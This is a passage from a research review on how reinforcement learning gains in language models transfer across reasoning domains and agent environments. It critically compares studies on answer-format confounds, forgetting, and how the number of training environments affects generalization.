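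Qwen improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after training on other domains, but it improved at logic, simulation and table problems mainly after training on the same kind of problem. The researchers suggest that Qwen saw a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning can draw out those abilities, while it has to learn something new for the other three domains.

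Transfer was also weaker on harder tests. Training on other domains helped with MATH500 and with the basic programming exercises of HumanEval and MBPP, but helped much less with AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. It made almost no difference on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, or on the hardest simulation test.

Two other studies found more transfer into less common domains. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a library that generates more than 100 kinds of problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time, with three runs for each comparison. Training on games raised algebra accuracy from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra accuracy to 52.9% and geometry accuracy from 0.8% to 23.2%. But training on algebra or games lowered accuracy on abstract pattern puzzles by about two points.

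Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on 1,000 problems from each of six domains. Training on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. Reading a table and tracing a program both require keeping track of many values, so the large gain may come from that shared skill rather than from a general way of reasoning.

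### Losses in programming and logic

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, concluded that mathematics training helps with puzzles but tends to harm programming. They trained Qwen2.5-7B both from its base version and from its instruction-tuned version. Their tests included Zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

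| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base | Competition mathematics | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base | Programming | 50.8 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Base | Knights and knaves | 68.4 | 60.4 | 51.8 | 94.3 | 30.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 69.0 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
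| Instruction-tuned | Competition mathematics | 72.6 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | Programming | 72.0 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 17.6 | 32.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | Knights and knaves | 73.2 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 99.1 | 17.9 |

The harm to programming varied with the training data, the benchmark and the starting model, which a single average for programming would not show. Training on competition mathematics lowered the base model's MBPP score by 25.6 points but raised its HumanEval score by 11.9. Training on Countdown, the number puzzle, lowered both scores, and HumanEval fell from 70.1% to 23.8%. The same Countdown training lowered the instruction-tuned model's scores by only about three points on HumanEval and two on MBPP.

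A larger study found little transfer from mathematics, even in larger models. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 of Guru's mathematics problems. The models improved on other mathematics tests, but their scores hardly changed on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. On Zebra puzzles, the larger models got worse as training continued, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters.

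These flat results are surprising compared with Guru's, because both groups used Qwen2.5 models and the same collection of problems. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the difference. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested their models every ten steps and kept the checkpoint with the best average across all tests. This favors checkpoints with good transfer and can hide losses that appear later. Tan and colleagues instead followed the scores throughout training.

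The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. In a separate 200-step experiment, Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared training on a full range of mathematics problems with training on a subset that left out most of the easy ones. The harder subset led to a higher AIME 2024 score (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but a lower HumanEval score (73.1% compared with 82.3%), with HumanEval accuracy dropping sharply after about 100 steps. Tan and colleagues used the filtered problems, so their models may have been prone to the same loss. Mathematics training can still improve programming, as in Huan and colleagues' experiment, where it raised LiveCodeBench scores by 10.9 points.

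### Learning how to answer

Learning the required answer format, which probably inflated some of the gains in mathematics, can also look like transfer. A model's score is

score = r × a

where r is the share of responses from which the scoring program can read an answer, and a is the accuracy of those answers. Suppose a base model gets 65% of its readable answers right but only 62% of its responses are readable. It scores 40%. Training on any subject that teaches it to finish and mark its answer clearly could raise the score to 65%, a gain of 25 points without any improvement in mathematics.

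The science scores in the four-domain table probably include a large effect of this kind. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but the model started at 8% to 11%. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still below chance. If the model was guessing both before and after training, an increase in readable responses from 40% to 78% would account for the whole rise. Even the gain from science training, to 36.9%, could come mostly from format if the model's readable answers were already fairly accurate. The science training set consisted of multiple-choice questions, which would have taught the model to answer in the form GPQA requires.

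Format learning could also explain much of the improvement in puzzle scores after mathematics training. The base model in the three-domain study scored 0.3% on Zebra puzzles, and training on a single domain (mathematics, programming or puzzles) raised this to between 18% and 35% in all seven runs. The instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% without any of this training, and mathematics training slightly lowered its score. However, mathematics training improved both versions' scores on knights and knaves puzzles, so better formatting on Zebra puzzles does not account for the whole effect.

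The games result in *REASONING GYM* has a similar weakness, since the models may have improved at algebra partly by learning to present their answers. They seem to have learned little about games. Reward on the games levelled off early, and in a separate experiment, training on several games raised accuracy on an unseen game only from 0% to 3.3%. The reward also included a bonus for proper formatting, which the models learned to earn almost immediately. The evaluation gave credit only for correct answers, but these still had to be readable.

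A domain with an unusual answer format might appear to need its own training data for the same reason. In the main Guru evaluation, five comparison models trained on mathematics or related subjects scored 0.1% to 1.2% on Zebra puzzles. The scoring gave partial credit, so even a random grid should have scored higher if it was readable. The two Guru models, which had trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4% and 45.2%. The difference probably reflects both skill at deduction and knowledge of how to fill in the grid. The losses on Zebra puzzles that Tan and colleagues reported could also involve format, because their mathematics training rewarded boxed answers while the puzzles required a structured table between tags.

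Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to limit the problem by training each model until its accuracy levelled off and checking their results on the larger model, which follows instructions better. These steps make the trained models easier to compare with one another, but their gains over the base model still include improvement from learning the format.

Changing the template, the fixed text around each question, can shift scores more than any cross-domain gain in these studies. After Li, Pan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on knights and knaves, it scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's standard template. The same switch lowered its score on knights and knaves from 99.1% to 62.7%. What a model learns about solving a problem can therefore depend heavily on how the question is presented.

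Zouak and colleagues also tested their counterexample-finding model on GSM8K, where the base model already formatted its answers correctly and scored 83%. Supervised fine-tuning left the score at 82%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 88%, averaged over four runs. This gain is small compared with those in the four-domain table, but it is better evidence that something other than answer format transferred.

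### Old abilities or a general method

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities from pretraining, training on almost any domain should improve performance in domains that were common in the pretraining data, while uncommon domains should improve mainly when the model is trained on them directly. If it teaches a general method of reasoning, training in one domain should also help with uncommon domains and hard problems.

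The mathematics results fit the first explanation well. In the three-domain study, the instruction-tuned model started at 69.0% on MATH500, and six of the seven single-domain runs ended between 72.0% and 74.6%, whether the training was in mathematics, programming or puzzles. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that training on chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. The gains that Qwen models made from random rewards also fit that explanation.

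It is less certain that pretraining exposure causes the difference between domains, because neither study proposing this explanation measured how much of each domain Qwen had seen. Common domains also tend to have familiar answer formats and moderately difficult test problems, which both make gains easier. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of pretraining from those of overlapping knowledge or of GRPO itself.

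A controlled experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* supports the explanation more directly. The researchers varied the share of a small model's pretraining data that set problems in a second context. Reinforcement learning produced no transfer to that context when the share was zero, but strong transfer when it was at least 1%. On problems of up to ten operations, the model mostly reused solution structures from the first context, but on longer problems it produced more new structures.

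The 1% figure does not carry over directly to large models, since 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens. But the experiment suggests that a little exposure can give reinforcement learning enough to build on. It also makes the distinction between old and new abilities less clear, because the model needed some earlier exposure but then went beyond the solution structures it already had.

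The evidence for a general method is weaker. Such a method could explain the gains from tables to simulation and from algorithmic tasks to geometry, but so could a shared skill or better formatting. The small gains on hard tests count against a general method but do not rule it out, because a general improvement may add few points when a model solves almost nothing. If training doubled success rates, a score of 30% would rise by 30 points, but a score of 2% would rise by only two. Testing each model many times on hard problems, and separately recording whether its answers were readable, would distinguish these possibilities better than one average score.

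Reinforcement learning also seems most likely to add coverage in uncommon domains. The 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its Guru-trained version at 64 attempts on AIME 2024, but both Guru models stayed ahead of their base models on Zebra puzzles as attempts increased. The researchers interpret the Zebra result as learning new skills. The low starting point on Zebra puzzles helps explain the difference, as it did for ProRL's graph-coloring result. But if the base model rarely filled in a readable grid, its score could understate its ability to work out the solution, even over many attempts.

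### Order and mixture

The order in which a model is trained on two subjects can change the results considerably. In the final evaluations by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science. The later mathematics training had brought the science score back to about the level of guessing, though a model that kept its science knowledge but stopped using the required answer format could score just as low.

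Mixing the subjects avoided the worst of these losses. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 78.2% in mathematics, 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic. Guru's mixed training also did at least as well as training on the target domain alone, but it used six times as many problems, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training.

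Training on a mixture of domains does not improve performance on every kind of problem. Li, Pan and colleagues found that training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the base model's average programming score from 67.5% to 44.9%. Adding programming problems prevented this drop, but the model trained on all three domains averaged 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone.

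A small training step on one domain helps another when their gradients point in broadly the same direction, so comparing gradients can help predict which domains will help each other. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same calculation to pairs of solutions. Yang, Liu and colleagues used the similarity between domains' gradients to choose which domain to train on next, while also favoring domains where the model got some attempts right and others wrong. Their method raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over one that considered only the mix of right and wrong attempts.

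*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compared how full training runs in different domains changed a model's parameters. In one middle layer, the changes from mathematics and science training had a cosine similarity of 0.022 in a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.051 in an 8-billion-parameter one. Identical directions would give 1, so most of each change was specific to its domain. But both values were well above the roughly 0.0001 typical of random changes to a hundred million parameters. Domain pairs with more similar changes also helped each other more on tests. Mathematics training raised GPQA scores by about five points, close to the gain from science training.

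The similarity was much lower, at most 0.0023 in magnitude, for every pair that included instruction following or tool use. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) likewise found that training in mathematics, programming and science improved one another, but the benefit did not carry over naturally to tool use. Its explanation is that the reasoning problems involved no tool calls or repeated interaction, so the model had no practice at deciding what to do after seeing the result of an action.

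## Agents trained in some environments and tested in others

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, it reads an observation, such as the text of a web page, and chooses an action, such as a search or a click, which affects what it observes next. In a common training set-up, the agent gets one reward at the end of the episode, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every action in the episode. Training therefore reinforces any habit that is common in successful episodes, whether or not it contributed to the success.

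Environments differ in what the agent sees, which actions it can take, what feedback follows a mistake, and what background knowledge helps. For example, if an environment lists the valid actions at every step, an agent can earn rewards by relying on the list, but this habit fails in an environment without one. A mathematics model has to get an unfamiliar answer format right only once per problem, while an agent has to use an unfamiliar interface at every step, and an early mistake can be impossible to recover from.

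### Training in one environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one text environment at a time, then tested them in all five:

- WebShop, a simulated online store
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft
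- ALFWorld, where it does household chores
- BabyAI, where it moves around a grid and handles objects

For the 7-billion-parameter model, training changed the scores by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
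| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, this model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.44 points in the others. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.32 points. Transfer was positive on average, but less than a tenth of the direct gain.

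More than 60% of the larger model's total gain in unseen environments came from BabyAI, which lists the valid actions and gives partial credit. Training in other environments produced no average gain on SearchQA and a small average loss on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute these results to strict checking and sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives the agent no hint about what to change.

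Training on SearchQA helped the most with WebShop, which also requires writing search queries. In one example, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and chose an irrelevant item. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item.

The largest loss was also on WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues argue that the model had come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions. That is plausible, but the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so training with such a list does not always make a model depend on it. Training without the list would test the explanation.

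Agents forgot little when they trained in one environment after another. When a model trained on WebShop was then trained on TextCraft, its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Its TextCraft score reached 82.5, slightly higher than after training on TextCraft alone. The order of training affected scores in environments the agent had not trained in. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order.

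### Losses in unseen environments

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck) or SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory). They report 18 scores for environments a model was not trained on, and 16 of them fell.

The original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting points. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other had supervised fine-tuning on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. From the second starting point, success rates changed as follows:

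| Training environment | Average characters per observation | Average steps per attempt | Change in the training environment (points) | Average change in the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that environments cause smaller losses when they give the agent more information to process and require more complex planning. They measure these features by the length of observations and the number of steps per attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban have high values on both measures, whereas WebShop needs fewer steps and ALFWorld has short observations.

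Many other features could produce the same ranking of only four environments, and the researchers call their evidence indicative. The number of steps is also a rough measure of planning, because they counted each failed attempt as the maximum of 50 steps. If the model failed as often as in the main test, failures account for about 43 of Sokoban's average of 44 steps, so the measure mostly reflects how often the starting model failed.

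Another possible explanation is that agents lose more in other environments when they learn more in training, since ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. To check this, the researchers trained agents longer on Sokoban, until the gain reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7. Longer training on SciWorld raised the gain to 41.8 points and the loss elsewhere from 2.2 to 4.0. Both the choice of environment and the amount of training therefore seem to affect how much agents lose elsewhere.

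The researchers then added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read about a monitor that shows a shopping page. When training started from the supervised model, the added text reduced the average loss from 4.7 points to 0.3 after WebShop training, from 3.7 to 2.5 after Sokoban training, and from 6.7 to 5.5 after ALFWorld training.

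This is stronger evidence than the ranking, because the researchers changed one feature and kept the task the same. But ALFWorld benefited about as little as Sokoban in this comparison, even though its observations were the shortest and it should have benefited most if the amount of text explained the improvement. WebShop, which has long product descriptions, benefited far more. Practice at ignoring irrelevant details may explain the improvement better than the amount of text does.

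Reasoning before each action also seemed to protect performance in environments the agent had not trained in. After ALFWorld training, the supervised model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. But the agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of reasoning during training from its effect during the test.

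### Why one study finds gains and the other losses

The choice of environments does not fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop:

| Starting model | WebShop score before and after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld score before and after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
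| Llama-3.1, after 20 steps on WebShop | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1, after supervised training | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

Three of the four Qwen scores rose, and all four Llama scores fell. (Another table in the Llama study gives WebShop scores of 10.8 and 17.8 after ALFWorld training, which would make those losses larger.)

The Qwen models came straight from general instruction tuning, so training in any environment could teach them to issue valid actions and keep working towards a goal. The Llama models had already had some agent training, and some of the skill they lost was newly acquired. After training on Sokoban, the model with 20 steps of WebShop training fell from 34.4% to 15.0% on WebShop. The supervised model, which had been trained on WebShop examples, fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%.

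However, supervised training made other skills more fragile. The supervised examples did not include Sokoban. After WebShop training, the supervised model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other Llama model's score stayed about the same.

The studies also scored agents differently. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit on WebShop, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. An agent that learns to find a product with most of the requested features, but in the wrong size, can improve its score under partial credit but not when only complete successes count. Neither study trained both model families with the same preparation and scoring, so the relative importance of these causes is unknown.

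Both studies measured average performance, so their results do not show whether coverage changed.

### Strategies that stop working

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, looked for transfer between tasks that models must solve from images. Their collection includes single-answer problems and games that take many moves. In four of the games, training on one changed the scores on the others as follows:

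| Training game | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | +97.4 | −2.7 | +6.5 | +8.6 |
| 2048 | +25.7 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Minesweeper | +45.0 | +1.0 | +41.3 | +9.6 |
| Sokoban | +35.4 | +0.9 | +5.1 | +26.3 |

In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In 2048, each move slides every tile on the board. Meng and colleagues suggest that agents trained on FrozenLake learn a "default strategy" of cautious local moves, which suits that game but works badly in 2048, where the player has to reorganize the whole board.

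The other eleven changes between games were gains, which seems to conflict with the paper's description of transfer between games as fragile. But scores on every game started close to zero, so agents could have improved by learning to read the screen and give a valid move, without learning a strategy that works in all four games. The large gains on FrozenLake after training on any other game fit this explanation.

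Among the single-answer problems, training on geometry lowered scores on puzzles by 3.4 points and on algorithmic tasks by 1.1. The answer to a geometry problem is often a single quantity that a model can estimate directly from the picture, while algorithmic tasks require it to simulate a process step by step. Meng and colleagues argue that broad categories transfer better than narrow ones. They rank a category called Cognition first, but their ranking includes each category's improvement on new tasks of its own kind. Without that improvement, Cognition falls to fifth of six, ahead of only geometry, so the harm from geometry is clearer than the benefit of breadth.

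An agent's harness, the software that passes it observations and carries out its actions, also affects what it learns. When Meng and colleagues varied the harness, agents largely failed to learn Sokoban if the prompt left out the rules or if they could not see their recent moves, but they did better at Minesweeper without the rules. Adding written captions to the images helped in all four tasks they tried. These experiments measured learning within a single game, so they don't show whether an agent trained with captions would come to depend on them, as Xi and colleagues suspect happened with BabyAI's list.

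### Adding more environments

Training an agent in many environments should make habits that work in only one of them less rewarding. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RLVE* with 400 programs that can each generate unlimited problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. Each problem takes a single answer, so the experiment tests variety without the complications of acting over many steps.

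The researchers set aside 50 of the environments for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others under the same set-up, with each larger collection containing all the smaller ones. Accuracy on the 50 unseen environments rose with the number of training environments for all four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion. Even a single environment supplied endless new problems, so more data of the same kind was not a substitute for variety.

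A larger collection of training environments might help because it teaches a more general method, or because it is more likely to include an environment similar to each test environment. If 2% of the available environments are similar enough to a given test environment to help with it, a random set of 4 has an 8% chance of including at least one, a set of 16 has a 28% chance, and a set of 256 has a 99% chance. Scores would therefore keep rising as the collection grew, even if all transfer came from these similar environments.

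Tests outside the collection provide some evidence of wider transfer. When the researchers continued training Nvidia's ProRLv2, this time on all 400 environments, its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing with ProRL's original data raised the average by only 0.49 points, even though it used more than three times as much computation.

Those two runs differed in more than variety, because the 400 environments also adjust their difficulty. Each begins with its easiest problems and adds a harder level when the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level. As a result, more groups of rollouts contain both right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs in order to learn. In a separate comparison on 256 environments, adjustable difficulty worked better than a fixed range, so part of the 3.37-point gain probably came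 from adjusting the difficulty.

In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 environments with working databases for agents that use software tools, in areas such as commerce, travel and finance. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 or all 85 environments, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Scores on BFCL, a separate test of function calling, increased each time.

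The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful. Three closely spaced sizes cannot show where the benefit levels off.

The effect of reinforcement learning alone was less consistent. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on multi-turn BFCL tasks from 33.5% to 41.4%. On τ²-Bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer while using tools, it raised the smallest model's score from 14.7% to 18.3% but lowered the largest model's from 32.3% to 29.1%. This training used only sequences of tool calls, without user conversations, which may explain the mixed results on τ²-Bench.

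### Environments with hidden rules

The largest gains in this group come from Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*. They began with mathematical decision problems whose best solution a program can calculate, then used a language model to turn each one into an interactive scenario. In an inventory problem, for example, the agent decides what to order and when, but has to discover the demand for each product by using the tools. The score compares the agent's result with that of a simple default policy and the best possible result:

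score = (agent's result − default result) / (best result − default result)

The researchers limit the score to between 0 and 1. If the default policy earns 200, the best possible plan earns 1,000, and the agent earns 800, the score is 0.75.

After Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, was trained on three families of problems, its average score rose by 0.56 on new problems from those families and by 0.63 on other kinds of optimization problems. The gains were 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of families that changed the structure of the decisions or restricted what the agent could investigate. Transfer was therefore no weaker on other optimization problems than on new problems from the training families, but it was much weaker when the nature of the interaction changed.

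To find out what the agent had learned, Shen and colleagues presented the same problems in three forms:

| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, with one final answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Interactive, with all the numbers given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Interactive, with the numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The untrained model could already solve the mathematics, and hiding the numbers made little extra difference. It mostly struggled to carry out a plan over many steps. In one seven-period task, it chose the best option for each period separately, spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods, and scored 0. The trained model planned for all seven periods together and scored 1.

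This result is hard to classify as either a new ability or sharpening. The model already had the mathematical method, and its output probabilities changed only modestly. But the method helped it little in the interactive version until training taught it to apply the method there. Testing the untrained model with many attempts at each interactive problem would show how often it could already apply the method.

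The trained model also improved on outside benchmarks. Its average on selected BFCL tests rose by 2.84 points, and a measure of travel-plan quality rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a simulated year of running online stores, the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844, and the untrained model went bankrupt once. Without the bankrupt run, the trained model's average would still be about 2.7 times higher, assuming that run was counted as zero. The store runs lasted more than 1,100 turns, compared with an average of about 60 in the generated environments. However, eight of the paper's nine authors also helped create the store benchmark, and the generated environments include inventory problems, so an independent test in a less similar setting would be more convincing.

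### How unfamiliar the tests are

Researchers use "unseen" for anything from a new puzzle in the same collection to a task with different tools and rules. The 50 test environments in *RLVE* came from a random split of one team's collection, so they are new tasks in a familiar style. ALFWorld and WebShop, by contrast, have little in common except that both use text.

Training an agent in one environment can lower its score in a similar one. Liu and colleagues describe SciWorld as involving manipulations similar to ALFWorld's, but in a laboratory. Training the supervised model on ALFWorld lowered its SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, a larger drop than training on Sokoban or WebShop caused. When two tasks look alike but require different commands, the agent may be more likely to use the wrong ones. Similarly, the navigation model in the study by Chu and colleagues probably kept giving compass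 directions after the rules changed.

The tool-use results suggest that subject matter also affects transfer. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the 85 tool environments, the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-Bench score rose from 32.0% to 44.0% on airline tasks but fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on telecom tasks. The seven training areas included travel but not telecom. Telecom scores fell for all three model sizes during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss each time.

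Earlier training can also make a supposedly new test familiar. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 106-billion-parameter Amazon model trained in eight successive stages. The general tool-use stage raised its score from 74.0% to 83.8% on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use. But the initial supervised stage had already included 3.6 million examples of general agent work, including a dataset made for τ²-Bench tasks. The team removed examples that overlapped with the test questions to guard against memorized answers, but the model had still trained on the same kind of task.

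The same model provides some evidence about forgetting at a larger scale. After the tool-use stage, it went through further training as a coding agent, as a search agent and on human preferences. Chang and colleagues point out that the order of the stages does not protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters. Even so, the model's MCP-Atlas score rose from 42.8% to 45.3% over those later stages, and its retail score rose from 83.8% to 85.3%.

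Most of the other agents in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and results for particular pairs of environments may not hold at other sizes. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models improved by almost the same amount on average in unseen environments. But for 6 of the 20 pairs of training and test environments, one model improved and the other got worse.

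## What the findings imply for narrow training environments

An agent trained in one environment usually improves a great deal there and only slightly elsewhere. A developer who wants a broadly capable agent therefore has to decide how many environments to build, how they should differ, and how long to train in each.

### What makes an environment narrow

An environment can be narrow because it has only one type of task, one set of tools, one set of rules, or one kind of verifier for checking success. A copy of Excel may come with hundreds of different tasks, but the agent always has the same commands. A collection of puzzles that each require one typed answer may vary in its rules but not in its tools.

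*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions available, how each action changes the state, what the agent observes, and the feedback it gets. A task is a goal within an environment, with constraints, a starting position and a test of success. Adding tasks changes what the agent has to achieve, while adding environments changes how its actions, observations or feedback work. Two programs count as the same environment if an agent cannot tell them apart by acting in them, so rewriting a program's code without changing its behavior adds no variety.

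Transfer between tasks in the same environment can be strong. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones. When their 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on the easy tasks in WebShop, the simulated store, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4. Easy and hard tasks shared the same tools, rules and verifier, so the agent could reuse what it had learned about them.

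### Two arguments about narrow training

On the pessimistic view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and only on the kind of task it practiced. Each environment would therefore improve one skill, and a developer who wanted to improve a thousand skills would have to build about a thousand environments.

According to the optimistic argument, success in an environment depends partly on general skills, such as planning ahead, checking results and recovering from mistakes. Reinforcement learning draws these skills out of the pretrained model or combines them in new ways. Across a large collection of environments, a general skill earns more reward than a habit that works in only one. With enough environments, the agent should become competent even at tasks nobody built an environment for.

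The evidence bears on the two premises of the pessimistic argument differently:

| Evidence | Training mostly sharpens | The improvement is local |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k before and after training | Supports this for many public models, with exceptions in programming | Has little bearing |
| Invented skills | Weakens this, because models solved combinations that they had rarely or never solved before | Weakens this, because practice with strings also helped with number puzzles |
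| Reinforcement learning compared with SFT | Supports this, because the model's outputs stayed close to the base model's | Weakens this, because mathematics training improved programming |
| Training on one reasoning subject | Mostly fits this, because mathematics improved after almost any training | Mixed, because logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on similar problems |
| Agents trained in one environment | Does not test this | Supports this, because average gains elsewhere were small and some scores fell |
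| Larger collections of environments | Does not test this | Weakens this, unless the gains came from environments similar to the tests |

The pessimistic conclusion depends more on locality than on sharpening. Training that only made a model more reliable at checking its own work would count as sharpening, but it could still improve performance on many tasks. Conversely, a model could learn a new skill that was useless outside one environment. The dispute over pass@k therefore doesn't settle how many environments a developer needs.

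Training in one environment sometimes damages performance in another, so the claim that each environment teaches one skill can also overstate the benefit. The optimistic argument is incomplete because it leaves out how many environments are enough.

### What a hundred environments might add

The results of Xi and colleagues show why it matters whether gains from different environments add up. Their 7-billion-parameter agent gained 41.5 points where it trained and an average of 3.44 points, about 8% as much, in other environments. Its average score before training was 37.4, which left 62.6 points to gain.

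If every environment added another 3.44 points on an untrained task, 19 environments would be enough for a perfect score. A hundred would add 344 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. A more realistic version of adding up is that each environment removes the same share of the remaining shortfall. That share is 3.44 / 62.6, or 5.5%, so after n environments

gain = 62.6 × (1 − 0.945^n)

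With 100 environments, the gain would be 62.4 points, which is almost a perfect score.

The gains would be much smaller if the environments mostly taught the same things. The study provides a small test of this, because the researchers also trained the agent in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. On average, its scores in the three remaining environments rose by 3.8 points, compared with 6.9 if the two separate gains had added up. The second environment therefore contributed only about a tenth as much as the first.

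Two simple patterns of overlap fit this result. In one, each new environment adds about a tenth as much as the previous one. In the other, each doubling of the number of environments increases the total gain by about 10%. The projected gains on an untrained task, in points, are:

| Assumption | 2 environments | 10 environments | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each removes 5.5% of the remaining shortfall | 6.7 | 27.0 | 62.4 |
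| Each doubling increases the gain by 10% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Each adds a tenth as much as the one before | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

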